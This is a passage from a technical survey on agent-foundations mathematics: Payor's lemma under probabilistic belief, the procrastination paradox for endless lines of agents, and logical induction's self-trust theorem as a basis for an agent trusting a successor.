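These worlds give K and J the probabilities we assumed, and every value of the symbol is as close to the true one as reflection requires. The argument that showed a truth-teller can have probability p also shows that such an assignment exists, if we start with the assignments that give K and J probability 0.9 each. P is not certain of K, so T does not prove K, and the lemma fails whichever way we read "proves". In the 10 per cent of worlds where K is false, the symbol gives J a lower value than K although K implies J, which breaks a rule of probability. The draft's principle doesn't make P certain that its symbol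 obeys this rule. Demski had pointed out this gap before Kumar wrote.

Demski's axioms are nevertheless consistent, because the consistent theory RKf contains them. The first is RKf's necessitation rule, and the fourth is one of its axioms. The second follows from necessitation and RKf's axiom that P(¬φ) = 1 − P(φ). For the third, Cieśliński and colleagues show that RKf proves P(φ) ≤ P(ψ) whenever φ → ψ has probability 1, and necessitation gives φ → ψ probability 1 when it is a theorem. Neither Demski nor Kumar mentions RKf, but its consistency answers Demski's question. RKf also proves K, and Payor's lemma holds in it for every threshold.

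The consistency proof for RKf uses only the probabilities 0 and 1, so it gives little evidence about how the axioms would work for a reasoner with a wide range of uncertain beliefs.

### Three agents with different thresholds

Critch's theorem concerns three agents that each search for proofs, possibly in different theories. Kumar adapted it to agents that act on probabilities and demand different levels of confidence. Suppose their thresholds are 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9. Let C₁, C₂ and C₃ be the sentences "agent 1 cooperates" and so on, and let E now mean that all three cooperate. Each agent cooperates if it is confident enough that the group is reliable, where reliability means that E is true if it has a probability of at least 0.9. The system can prove this about their programs:

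1. B_0.6(B_0.9(E) → E) → C₁
2. B_0.75(B_0.9(E) → E) → C₂
3. B_0.9(B_0.9(E) → E) → C₃

A probability of at least 0.9 meets all three thresholds, so the system also proves:

4. B_0.9(B_0.9(E) → E) → E

This is Payor's premise, so the system proves E and all three agents cooperate. The threshold inside the brackets must be at least as high as the most demanding agent's. If it were 0.6, line 2 of Payor's proof would show only that when E has a probability of at least 0.6, the group's reliability does too. That would not be enough for agent 3.

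Kumar gives each agent its own probabilities, but line 4 works only if they share one assignment. Otherwise, we can't infer agent 1's confidence from agent 3's. We can repair this by adapting Critch's original construction. Let D(φ) mean that agent 1 gives φ a probability of at least 0.6, agent 2 gives it at least 0.75 and agent 3 gives it at least 0.9. If each agent's probabilities satisfy Demski's axioms, D satisfies necessitation and weak distribution. The agents can then replace B_0.9(E) → E with D(E) → E, and each can apply its own threshold to its own probability for that conditional. Together, their rules give D(D(E) → E) → E, and the lemma again yields E.

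Under Demski's axioms, the strategy does not follow the rule "I will only cooperate if there are no defectors", to which Kumar compares it. If a program that always defects replaces agent 3, and the system can prove this from the program's code, then the system refutes E. It therefore proves that E has probability 0 and that B_0.9(E) is false. The implication B_0.9(E) → E is then provable and has probability 1, so agents 1 and 2 cooperate with a known defector.

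Agents that rely on proof avoid this problem. A commenter under Critch's post noticed that they, too, would cooperate if they could prove that E has no proof, but by Gödel's theorem they cannot. A probabilistic reasoner, however, can recognise that it does not believe E, which here makes it exploitable.

The agents could protect themselves by also requiring E to meet their thresholds. But by line 2 of Payor's proof, an agent that believes E to a given degree already believes in the group's reliability to that degree, so the original requirement becomes redundant and the rule reduces to "cooperate if you are confident that everyone will". If all three agents follow this rule and otherwise defect, E is equivalent to "E has a probability of at least 0.9". This is a truth-teller, and the 2013 reflection principle allows it to have probability 0 as well as probability 1, so cooperation isn't guaranteed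 without Löb's theorem.

### Proving that cooperation is probable

The agents above always carry out their rules, but a commenter under Kumar's post considered unreliable agents, which cooperate only with some probability when their thresholds are met. If each of three agents cooperates with a probability of at least 0.9, the chances of failure add up to at most 0.3, so all three cooperate with a probability of at least 0.7. The argument applies Payor's lemma with φ as B_0.7(E) instead of E. Each agent now checks whether the group is reliable about φ, and cooperates with a probability of at least 0.9 if its threshold is met. These rules together imply φ when all the thresholds are met, so the lemma proves B_0.7(E).

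The guarantee weakens quickly. With agents that cooperate with a probability of 0.7, it falls to 0.1, and at two thirds it disappears.

Demski found it interesting that the method works with unreliable agents, but he stressed how much the conclusion changes. If arithmetic proves E, and we trust arithmetic on such matters, we can conclude that the agents cooperate. If it proves only B_0.7(E), we can expect them to cooperate to the extent that the probabilities are reliable. Similarly, Cieśliński and colleagues think that even a proof that a statement has probability 1 is not a compelling reason to believe the statement.

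### From a fixed strategy to a decision procedure

Two years after his first post, Demski asked in *Comparing Payor and Loeb* what an agent could do with the lemma. An agent can use Löb's theorem in any decision problem. For each available action, it looks for consequences it can prove would follow if it took that action, then takes the action with the best consequence it found. Choosing this way makes a desirable belief come true.

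This procedure is fragile because cooperation can depend on exactly which theory each participant uses. An agent that is nearly certain that both PA and a slightly stronger theory are sound should hardly care which one it reasons in, but when cooperation is based on Löb's theorem, that choice can decide whether the agents cooperate. Demski hoped that a procedure based on Payor's lemma, in which trust instead of belief would imply the desired outcome, would cope better with uncertainty.

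He had not found one that works with probabilities. The strategy in Critch's theorem applies to a known game in which someone has already defined what counts as cooperation, whereas a general procedure would have to find the desirable outcome itself. For provability, procedures based on the two results are closely related, but the equivalence that connects them comes from Löb's theorem and so fails for threshold belief. *Payor's Lemma*, a reference page on the discussion forum LessWrong, last edited in May 2026, still describes the lemma as "possibly" having a probabilistic generalisation. RKf shows that it does have one. The page also raises the hope of cooperation between uncertain agents, which is further off because of how the threshold strategy treats defectors.

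A commenter under Demski's 2025 post compared the lemma to an assurance contract, in which people promise to pay for a project if enough others do. The lemma guarantees that the project is funded if everyone signs, but not that it is worth funding. The commenter also warned that an agent that acts on whatever it believes will happen can bring about a bad outcome as easily as a good one.

Payor's lemma gives a reasoner a way to reach a belief, but it does not certify a successor. Suppose the agent at the reservoir takes φ to be Safe(b) and B_0.9 to be its successor's threshold belief. To use the lemma, it must prove that b is safe if the successor is at least 90 per cent confident of its own reliability about b. Agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma can make the corresponding premise true by following a rule, because E is a statement about what they will do. The successor cannot do the same for Safe(b),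 because no rule in its program can make a weak dam hold. The lemma also implies that the agent can prove the premise only for actions it can already prove safe, so the lemma does not help it approve the plans it wanted a successor to find.

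## The procrastination paradox

The procrastination paradox arises when every agent in a sequence trusts its successor completely, unlike the Löbian obstacle, which arises because an agent cannot trust its successor enough.

### The button

The procrastination paradox involves an endless line of agents numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, where agent n is in charge on day n. On its day, an agent can press a button or leave it for the next agent. All the agents want at least one of them to press the button, no matter when.

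Let Press(n) be the sentence "agent n presses the button" and Later(n) the sentence "some agent after n presses the button". Agent n reasons in a theory Uₙ. It searches for a proof of Later(n) for a limited time, leaves the button alone if it finds one, and presses it otherwise. The rule seems harmless because an agent leaves the button alone only after proving that a later agent will press it.

Now suppose that each theory in the line proves that the next one is sound. Agent n can then argue as follows:

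1. Agent n+1 will either press the button or leave it.
2. If agent n+1 presses it, some agent after n presses it.
3. If agent n+1 leaves it, then agent n+1 has proved Later(n+1) in Uₙ₊₁.
4. Whatever Uₙ₊₁ proves is true, so in that case some agent after n+1 presses it.
5. Either way, some agent after n presses the button.

This proves Later(n), and the proof is short enough for an agent with a reasonable amount of time to find, so agent n does not press the button. The same argument applies to every agent, so none of them ever presses the button, even though each has a proof that another agent will.

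The mistake is in line 4. Agent 0's conclusion is true if agent 1's is, agent 1's is true if agent 2's is, and so on, but no agent's conclusion is true independently of the others. The sequence of agents is like a proof by induction that has the inductive step but no base case.

### Theories with only nonstandard models

In a note from MIRI's December 2013 research workshop, Yudkowsky reports a result by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong that he calls the Procrastination Theorem. It states that if each theory Uₙ in an infinite sequence of theories extending PA proves the soundness of the next, then all of the theories have only nonstandard models. Here, proving soundness means that for every formula φ(x), Uₙ proves "for all x, if Uₙ₊₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x)".

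The agents' argument shows that Uₙ proves Later(n), using the soundness of Uₙ₊₁ for only one sentence, Later(n+1). Uₙ therefore proves that some agent presses the button. But it also proves, for each particular agent m, that m does not press it, because m's program is a finite computation that can be checked in Uₙ. So Uₙ is ω-inconsistent. The argument assumes that a program could list the sequence of theories, since otherwise the agents' programs could not refer to it.

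An ω-inconsistent theory can still be consistent, and every consistent theory has a model. In a model of U₀, the line begins with agents 0, 1, 2 and so on, none of whom press the button. The line also contains agents whose numbers are larger than every ordinary whole number, and one of them presses it. Counting back from that agent one day at a time never reaches an ordinary day. The sentence "some agent presses the button" is true in this model, but the agent that makes it true is not in the original line.

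Such sequences do exist. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had constructed one in their paper on tiling agents, and its theories are consistent but unsound. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes an alternative, developed with Christiano, in which the agents trust each other less. Each Uₙ consists of PA and one extra axiom:

If n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Uₙ₊₁ is consistent.

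If ZFC, the standard axiom system for set theory, is consistent, then PA proves, for each particular n, that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, so each Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent.

Fallenstein's argument that these theories are consistent starts by supposing that ZFC is inconsistent. Some number is then the first to code a contradiction in ZFC. At that number, the extra axiom adds nothing, so the theory is equivalent to PA. The theory before it is PA plus the consistency of PA, the one before that adds the consistency of this stronger theory, and so on back to U₀. There are finitely many theories in this sequence, and ZFC proves that they are all consistent. ZFC therefore proves that either ZFC or U₀ is consistent. If U₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could verify this and so prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem would make ZFC inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent,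 U₀ and the rest of the theories are too. Their extra axioms are then true, so the theories are sound.

If an agent knows that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent, it can trust Uₙ₊₁'s proofs about some goals. Suppose a computation can check whether the water in a reservoir has risen above the dam by any given day, and Uₙ₊₁ proves that it never does. If this were false, the water would rise too high on some day, and PA could prove that by computation. Uₙ₊₁ includes PA, so it would be inconsistent. Fallenstein's example of this kind of goal is "do not destroy the world".

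The button goal is different because no finite computation can refute it. If nobody presses the button in the first million days, somebody may still press it later. A consistent theory can therefore prove Later(n+1) when it is false, and the agents in Fallenstein's sequence can no longer use line 4 of their argument. But somebody does press the button. If nobody did, agent 0 would have left it unpressed after proving Later(0). Later(0) would then be false, but U₀ proves no falsehoods.

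Fallenstein's theories become weaker along the sequence, since each proves the next one's consistency and the next cannot prove its own. However, the ordinal that logicians use to measure a theory's strength eventually stops falling, because no sequence of ordinals decreases forever. The agents also approve their successors only one at a time. PA cannot prove that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent. If it could, U₀ would be inconsistent, by an argument like Löb's.

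### The same failure with probabilities

In the MIRI paper *Procrastination in Probabilistic Logic*, Fallenstein showed that the assignment P from MIRI's 2013 draft fails the simple test that the button provides. P seems better suited to an endless line of agents because they can all use the same P, and no theory has to be weaker than the one before.

One can derive such a failure from the following assumptions:

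- P is coherent over a theory T that includes PA and has no axioms about the symbol for P. It satisfies the 2013 reflection principle, so it is certain of the open intervals in which its own values lie.
- Every agent can consult the exact values of P. This is an idealisation, since no program can compute them.
- Agent n leaves the button if P(Later(n)) = 1 and presses it otherwise.
- T proves that the agents follow this rule, so for every n it proves Press(n) ↔ P(⌜Later(n)⌝) < 1. The diagonal lemma supplies a formula Press for which this holds.

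Suppose that, for some n, P gives Later(n) a probability below 1.

1. Any agent after n+1 is also after n, so Later(n+1) implies Later(n) and has a probability below 1 as well.
2. By reflection, P is certain that Later(n+1) has a probability below 1.
3. By the agents' rule, P is certain that agent n+1 presses the button.
4. P is therefore certain of Later(n), which contradicts the assumption.

So P(Later(n)) = 1 for every n. Every agent leaves the button, and P is certain of something that never happens.

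The button still goes unpressed if the agents demand less than certainty. Suppose each agent presses it if P(Later(n)) is below 0.99. The same four steps show that P(Later(n)) is never below 0.99, so no agent presses. The same is true for any other threshold above 0.

In the classical argument, each agent relies on the soundness of its successor's theory to prove that a later agent will press the button. In the probabilistic version, no agent assumes that a statement is true because P gives it high probability. The contradiction arises because P includes information about its own values, and with that information the only probability it can consistently give Later(n) is 1. T can still be sound. It doesn't prove Later(n), because T's symbol for P can refer to the actual values of P, and under that interpretation no agent presses the button.

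Reflection settles what P believes about the line as a whole, but not what it believes about any particular agent. Since P(Later(n)) is exactly 1, reflection leaves open whether the symbol gives Later(n) the value 1 or a value infinitesimally below it, and agent n's behaviour depends on which it is. Adapting the existence proof for P, as we did for the truth-teller, shows that the principle allows both of these extremes:

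- P gives every Press(n) probability 0. It is then right about each agent and wrong only about the line. In almost every world, the agent that presses the button has a number beyond the ordinary ones, as in the models of U₀.
- P gives every Press(n) probability 1. It then expects every agent to press the button and is wrong about all of them.

Reflective oracles, which grew out of the 2013 work, fail in a similar way. Such an oracle answers questions about the probable output of randomized programs that can themselves consult the oracle. Let Bₙ be a program that reports whether agent n or any later agent presses the button, by checking agent n and then running Bₙ₊₁. Agent n must press the button if Bₙ₊₁ has a probability below 1 of reporting a press, and otherwise may either press or not. If Bₙ had a probability below 1 of reporting a press, Bₙ₊₁ would too. Agent n would then have to press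 the button, which would raise the probability for Bₙ to 1. The oracle must therefore give every Bₙ probability 1, which is consistent with nobody pressing the button. This chain of programs replaces the phrase "there is an agent", which the logical version uses to define Later(n).

### Would countable additivity help?

A coherent P can assign probability 0 to every Press(n) and still assign probability 1 to the statement that some agent presses the button, because coherence constrains only finite combinations of sentences.

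If each agent has probability 0 of pressing the button, countable additivity rules out a positive probability that some agent presses it. The probability that some agent presses it is the limit, as k grows, of the probability that at least one of the first k agents does. That probability is 0 for every k, so the limit is also 0.

However, no assignment that satisfies the 2013 reflection principle can be countably additive. As noted earlier, P is certain that the liar sentence G has a probability below 1, and therefore below 1 − 1/k for some whole number k. But for each particular k, reflection makes P certain that G's probability is above 1 − 1/k. P is therefore certain that some k works but gives probability 0 to each particular k working, just as it can with the agents. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* uses G in this way to confirm that standard worlds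 have probability 0, the probabilistic counterpart of having only nonstandard models.

One could instead keep countable additivity and give up introspection. Cieśliński and colleagues study such a theory, RKσ, the countably additive counterpart of RKf. It uses the real numbers rather than the rationals, because a sequence of rationals may have an irrational limit. RKσ is consistent, and everything it proves in purely mathematical language is true, but it is ω-inconsistent.

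The proof adapts an argument that McGee used for the Friedman–Sheard theory, a theory of truth that also applies to sentences containing the word "true". We can restate it with a new line of agents. Let σ₀ be the sentence "some agent presses the button", let σ₁ be "σ₀ has probability 1", let σ₂ be "σ₁ has probability 1", and so on. Agent n presses the button if and only if σₙ has a probability below 1. Agent 0 therefore presses the button unless it is certain that some agent will, and agent 1 presses the button unless it is certain that σ₀ has probability 1. The diagonal lemma allows σ₀ to refer to every sentence in this list, including itself.

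1. Suppose nobody presses the button. Then every σₙ has probability 1, including σ₀.
2. Since "some agent presses the button" has probability 1, countable additivity implies that for some k, the first k agents have a positive probability of including one that does. So at least one of them, say agent n, has a positive probability of pressing it.
3. "Agent n does not press the button" therefore has a probability below 1. But agent n leaves the button exactly if σₙ has probability 1, which is what σₙ₊₁ states.
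4. So σₙ₊₁ has a probability below 1, and agent n+1 presses the button, which contradicts line 1.

RKσ can carry out this argument, so it proves σ₀. By necessitation, it then proves that σ₀ has probability 1, which means that agent 0 leaves the button unpressed. This is σ₁, so necessitation gives it probability 1, and agent 1 also leaves the button unpressed. RKσ has already proved that some agent presses the button, yet in the same way it proves for each particular agent that it does not.

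In RKσ, countable additivity helps produce this kind of mismatch between the general claim and its instances, although it was meant to prevent it. Cieśliński and colleagues consider ω-inconsistency almost as bad as inconsistency, and conclude that RKσ is not an acceptable background theory for studying disputed principles about probability. They also note that philosophers have long doubted whether subjective probabilities should be countably additive.

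All of RKf's theorems are true on the standard interpretation, so it can't prove both that some agent presses the button and, for each particular agent, that this agent doesn't. RKσ is ω-inconsistent, but it proves truths of arithmetic that RKf can't.

### Giving the agents a reason not to wait

The agents put off pressing the button because they lose nothing by waiting. Suppose each agent gets 100 points if any of them presses it, and nothing if nobody does. An agent that is certain someone will press the button later then expects 100 points whether or not it presses the button itself.

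**Discounting delay.** Suppose a press loses 10 per cent of its value with each day of delay. Agent 0 can get 100 points by pressing the button now and at most 90 by leaving it to later agents, so it presses the button, however certain it is that one of them would. Believing that someone will eventually press the button no longer justifies waiting, because the value of the press depends on when it happens. A press by agent 100, for example, is worth less than 0.003 points today.

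Discounting only works if waiting has no advantage that outweighs the discount. Agents usually build successors to do the job better. If each agent would press the button 20 per cent more effectively than its predecessor, the press is worth 120 × 0.9 = 108 points to agent 0 when agent 1 does it, and more when a later agent does. An agent certain that somebody will press the button then has a reason to leave it to a successor again, and so does every agent after it. One can rule out such cases by requiring that sufficiently late events make very little difference to the total value.

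But discounting also changes the goal. The original goal valued a late press as much as an early one, and some goals that people care about are like this. Suppose an agent values each day that a civilisation exists, with a discount of 1 per cent a day. A civilisation that lasts 1,000 days and then dies is worth 99.996 per cent as much as one that lasts forever. Lowering the discount rate only postpones the date after which the future hardly matters to the agent.

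**A finite horizon.** If the line has only 1,000 agents, and they all know this, agent 999 has no successor and presses the button. The other agents still leave the button to their successors, but their reasoning is now correct because the induction has a base case. Yudkowsky notes that the ladder of theories built up from PA descends only finitely, so it also imposes a horizon, and the agent at the bottom has to press the button.

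A horizon rules out an agent that can approve successors indefinitely, and it doesn't make the agents act early. If each handover has a 1 per cent chance of ending the succession, the chance that agent 999 ever gets its turn is about 1 in 23,000.

The paradox arguably doesn't matter in practice, because every real line of agents is finite, and many ways of making decisions go wrong when there are infinitely many opportunities to wait. But a person told about the endless line can see at once that an agent has to press the button, since leaving it to others will never work if they all reason the same way. A formal system that misses this fails to capture something about how people reason.

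An agent has a reason to press the button itself if it considers the risk that the line of agents will end before a successor can. If each handover has a 1 per cent chance of ending the line before the next agent can press the button, leaving it to a successor is worth at most 99 points and pressing it is worth 100, so Agent 0 presses it. Unlike discounting, this does not change the goal, since the agent is still indifferent to when the button is pressed.

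To make an agent press the button, the doubt has to be about whether there will be another chance. Suppose instead that each attempt to press the button fails 1 per cent of the time, but there is always another agent to try again. An endless line of agents that all try would succeed with probability 1. An agent that expects its successors to try therefore loses nothing by leaving the button, so all of them may leave it. Accidental presses would still achieve the goal. If agents that mean to leave the button press it by accident 1 per cent of the time, independently of one another, the chance of a press within 500 days is over 99 per cent.

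An agent that assumes a fixed chance of failure no longer trusts its successor completely, although complete trust was the purpose of using an unending line of theories that prove each other sound. A small doubt also does not always stop agents from deferring. Suppose each handover has a 1 per cent chance of failure, and each agent would press the button 2 per cent more effectively than the one before. If agent 0 would score 100 points by pressing the button itself, it expects 102 × 0.99, or about 101 points, from leaving it to agent 1. Every later agent can make the same calculation, but the chance that the line of agents still exists after 500 handovers is less than 1 per cent.

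## Trusting future beliefs as evidence

The agents with the button assumed that everything their successors concluded was true. People usually trust their own later judgement in a weaker way. Someone who learns that a week of checking will leave them 95 per cent sure of an answer has good reason to be about 95 per cent sure of it now. They can treat their later confidence as evidence without having proof that they will be right.

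Van Fraassen's exact version of this idea leads to contradictions once sentences can refer to their own probabilities. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proved that a computable reasoner, called a logical inductor, can satisfy an approximate version. In 2013, Yudkowsky had asked for a computable theory of probabilities that describe themselves and a worked example of a self-modifying agent. The paper supplies the theory but not the example.

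### Prices that no trader can exploit

FairBot either finds a proof within its budget or it doesn't. *Math for AI safety* presents logical induction as one way to decide what to believe about a sentence before the search ends.

On each day n, a logical inductor gives every sentence φ a probability P_n(φ). We can think of this as the price of a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process outputs theorems. By day n, for example, it might have output every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

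A trader is a program that outputs a trading strategy for each day n in time polynomial in n. The strategy sets how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, depending on the prices through that day. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not, across every way of settling the sentences that the published theorems leave open. For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day can lose only what it spends before the theorem is published, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no trader can exploit.

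A strategy must be a continuous function of the prices, so a tiny change in price can cause only a tiny change in the order. Continuity allows the framework to handle self-reference, as with a share in the sentence "the price of this share today is below 50 cents". A trader who bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above would trade at every price. But if the trader's strategy is continuous, and it buys at 49 cents and sells at 51, there must be some price in between at which it does neither.

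Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that finds such prices. On day n, it combines a growing list of traders into a single trader, limiting how much each can lose. It then finds prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. These gains total at most $1 over all days, so the combined trader cannot exploit the market. If any trader on the list could exploit it, the combined trader could too, so none of them can. Like the existence proof for the 2013 assignment P, the argument uses a fixed-point theorem. But each day's problem involves only finitely many sentences, and the algorithm needs only an approximate solution, which it can find by brute-force search.

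Each sentence's price converges, and the limits form a coherent probability assignment. More usefully, the inductor learns patterns before the deductive process can confirm them. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For large n, the inductor assigns probability near 1 by day n to the nth output being 0, 1 or 2, even if computing that output takes a trillion days. If it didn't, a trader could keep buying the underpriced shares and wait for them to pay out.

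### Knowing its own prices

A theory that can describe computations can describe the inductor, so the inductor also assigns prices to sentences about its own prices. It learns to price these sentences accurately, up to a small error. Suppose the price of φ on day n lies inside or outside an interval by some margin. That day, the inductor assigns the claim that the price is in the interval a price near 1 if it is inside and near 0 if it is outside. The margin and the distance from 1 or 0 both shrink to zero as n grows.

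The paper's paradoxical sentences show how prices behave at the edge of an interval. For each day n, let χ_n be equivalent to "the price of χ_n on day n is below 0.8". If the price were below 0.79 on infinitely many days, χ_n would be true on all of them, and a trader could profit by buying. If it were above 0.81 on infinitely many days, a trader could profit by selling. The price of χ_n on day n therefore converges to 0.8.

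The 2013 assignment also gives a liar sentence a probability equal to its threshold, but only by spreading probability over worlds that contain infinitesimals. Here each χ_n is about a specific price on a specific day, and anyone with enough computing power can check whether it is true. As n grows, the share of these sentences that are true keeps returning to within any given distance of 80 per cent. No efficient trader can predict which side of 0.8 the price will fall on.

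### The self-trust theorem

To compare present with later beliefs, Garrabrant and colleagues use a function f that assigns a later day f(n) to each day n. The later day might be n + 1 or 2ⁿ. The self-trust theorem concerns a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on that an efficient program can write down, and thresholds p_n:

E_n(1(φ_n) × w_n) ≳ p_n × E_n(w_n), where w_n = Ind_δ(P_f(n)(φ_n) > p_n).

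- E_n(X) is the value that the inductor expects X to have, according to its prices on day n.
- 1(φ_n) is 1 if φ_n is true and 0 if it is false.
- w_n is a weight that records whether the later price of φ_n is above p_n. It is 0 if the later price is at most p_n, rises in a straight line as the price goes from p_n to p_n + δ, and is 1 above that. The width δ can also shrink from day to day.
- ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that disappears as n grows".

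Dividing both sides by E_n(w_n) shows, roughly, that the current probability of φ_n, conditional on its later probability being above p_n, is at least p_n.

Suppose the inductor assigns a 30 per cent chance to φ later having a price of 0.99, and a 70 per cent chance to it having a price of 0.2. By a related theorem in the paper, the present price approximately equals the expected later price, so φ's present price is about 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.437. With a threshold of 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the weight is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The self-trust theorem then gives "φ is true and will have a price of 0.99" a probability of at least 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285. Conditioning on the high later price therefore raises φ's probability from about 0.437 to at least 0.285 / 0.3 = 0.95.

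The proof starts on the later day and works back:

1. On day f(n), the inductor's price for φ_n determines the weight w_n. Its expectation of 1(φ_n) × w_n is therefore close to P_f(n)(φ_n) × w_n.
2. This is at least p_n × w_n, because w_n is 0 unless P_f(n)(φ_n) is above p_n.
3. So the inequality in the theorem holds for the expectations on day f(n), apart from a vanishing error.
4. It must then hold for the expectations on day n too. If it kept failing by some fixed amount, a trader could buy the undervalued combination on day n and sell it for more on day f(n).

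The inductor's beliefs fit this pattern because a trader would profit if they didn't. The inductor never proves that its later beliefs are true.

The self-trust theorem concerns the cases in which the later self does believe φ, which are the ones that matter to the agent at the reservoir. By contrast, a reasoner can give the conditional B_0.9(φ) → φ a high probability simply because it doubts that its successor will believe φ. The theorem also covers plans that nobody has found yet, since φ_n can be the sentence "the plan that the program outputs on day f(n) is safe". The agent can write this sentence down immediately, even if finding the plan takes years.

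### Why the threshold has to be gradual

With a sharp threshold in place of the weight w_n, the theorem would be false. Let φ_n be equivalent to "the price of φ_n on day f(n) is at most 0.9". The sharp version would require the probability of

"φ_n is true and its later price is above 0.9"

to be at least 0.9 times the probability of

"the later price of φ_n is above 0.9".

The first sentence contradicts itself, so its probability tends to 0. The second is equivalent to ¬φ_n. The later price of φ_n tends to 0.9 by the argument for χ_n, and the present price must match the expected later price. So ¬φ_n has a probability of about 0.1, and the sharp version would require 0 to be at least 0.09.

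With the gradual weight and δ = 0.01, a later price of 0.9001 has a weight of only 0.01. The gap between the later price of φ_n and 0.9 eventually becomes smaller than any width δ that an efficient program can specify, even one that shrinks with n, so the weight tends to 0. Both sides of the inequality then tend to 0, and the contradiction disappears.

The inductor can thus distrust its later self when distrust is justified. Given that the later price of φ_n is strictly above 0.9, the inductor is nearly certain that φ_n is false. Given only that the price is above roughly 0.89, it gives φ_n a probability of about 0.9.

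Philosophers who study deference to experts have also replaced an equation with an inequality, but for a different reason. If you learn all of an expert's probabilities and adopt them exactly, you become certain what those probabilities are, so the expert must have been certain of them too. Exact deference therefore rules out modest experts, who are unsure of their own opinions. In *Deference Done Better* (2021), Dorst and colleagues proposed a principle called Total Trust, which *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) links to accuracy. An agent that totally trusts an expert expects any quantity X to be at least 0, given that the expert expects it to be at least 0. If X is 1(φ) − p, the agent gives φ a probability of at least p, given that the expert does.

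This is the self-trust theorem with a sharp threshold and no error. It fails for E, the sentence "the expert gives E a probability below 1/2", which also refuted the interval version of van Fraassen's principle. Total Trust can still hold in the models that epistemologists use, where propositions are sets of possible worlds and there may be no set that corresponds to E. In a language with the diagonal lemma, the inequality also needs the gradual threshold.

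### Consistency up to a given length of proof

By Gödel's theorem, a consistent theory Γ that includes PA cannot prove its own consistency, but a logical inductor can come to believe something close to it. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, as n grows, an inductor based on Γ becomes nearly certain on day n that Γ has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols. The same is true for any other consistent theory with recognisable axioms, even a stronger one, so an inductor based on PA can learn to trust ZFC in this way if ZFC is consistent.

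A reasoner that assumed every theory was consistent until it found a contradiction would pass this test too, but the inductor also learns to recognise inconsistent theories. If an efficient program lists theories that are all inconsistent, the inductor becomes nearly certain by day n that the nth theory is inconsistent, even if its shortest contradiction is far too long to find by then.

Belief in consistency up to a given length gives an agent a reason to trust a successor that relies on proofs. Suppose the successor proves that the water will stay below the top of the dam for the next thousand years, and a computation of known length could check this claim. If the claim were false, the successor's theory would be inconsistent, as in Fallenstein's sequence of theories, and the contradiction would have a limited length. The inductor already assigns a very low probability to such a contradiction.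 Γ could reach the same conclusion by searching every proof of that length, but the inductor accepts it long before such a search could finish.

By contrast, the probability that the inductor assigns to the general statement "Γ is consistent" converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because both the statement and its negation are consistent with Γ. The deductive process never outputs anything that rules out a non-standard number coding a proof of a contradiction. The inductor can therefore be nearly certain of each case it considers and still remain uncertain about the generalisation forever.

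### Limits of the guarantee

The error in the self-trust theorem shrinks to zero in the limit, but the theorem does not give a day by which it is small. A logical inductor would still be one if its prices on the first million days were replaced with nonsense, because a trader can make only finite gains in a million days. An agent that must decide today whether to hand over the reservoir therefore cannot use the theorem to tell whether the error is small yet.

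A better algorithm could not remove this problem in general. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any level below 1, such as 0.99, and calculate a day after which the sentence's price would stay above that level if the sentence were a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence was provable by searching for a proof while checking whether its price was below one of these levels after the corresponding day. If the sentence has no proof, its price converges to less than 1, so the second check eventually succeeds. No program can decide provability in such a theory, so no program can calculate these days. Garrabrant and colleagues also describe their algorithm's running time as abysmal and do not intend it for practical use.

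The theorem applies to sequences of sentences that an efficient program can generate, and it describes how the inductor treats the later sentences in such a sequence. It does not guarantee anything about one particular sentence on one particular day, such as a claim that a new kind of dam will hold.

**The guarantee is weak for unlikely beliefs.** The error applies to the product of the sentence's truth value and the weight, so it matters more when the expected weight is small. Suppose the inductor assigns a 2 per cent probability to later being 95 per cent sure of φ, and the error is 0.01. The guaranteed probability of φ in that case falls from 0.95 to (0.019 − 0.01) / 0.02 = 0.45. A successor is most useful when it reaches conclusions that its predecessor did not expect, and the guarantee is weakest in those cases.

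The theorem covers only an inductor's trust in its own future beliefs. The proof depends on a trader that buys on day n and sells on day f(n) at the inductor's own price. If a successor of another design is confident of φ, the trader still can't sell at a high price unless the original inductor has come to share that confidence by day f(n). The inductor may learn from experience that another system is reliable, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

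*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) addresses the different problem of predicting a world that contains other agents with the same predictor. Its agents can consult an oracle that reports the predictor's own predictions, and the paper shows that a self-consistent oracle of this kind exists. Such an oracle can help an agent foresee what a copy of itself will predict, but this does not give the agent a reason to think the prediction is accurate.

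### From beliefs to actions

Trust in an expert's beliefs can justify letting the expert decide. Suppose an agent can open a spillway or keep it closed, and let X be the value of opening it minus the value of keeping it closed. An expert with the same goals opens the spillway if it expects X to be at least 0. If the agent totally trusts the expert, then the agent expects X to be at least 0 given that the expert opens the spillway, and at most 0 given that the expert keeps it closed. The agent therefore expects letting the expert choose to be at least as good as committing to either option in advance.

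The self-trust theorem does not directly give an agent this kind of confidence in a successor that chooses among many plans. Suppose the successor assesses ten plans each day. On half the days, it gives each plan a 90 per cent chance of being safe, and all of them are. On the other days, it gives 90 per cent to just one plan, picked at random, and that plan is unsafe. Over 100 days, any particular plan gets 90 per cent on 55 days on average and is safe on 50 of them, so the agent is right to trust the successor about each plan separately. But if the successor carries out one 90 per cent plan every day, it acts unsafely half the time.

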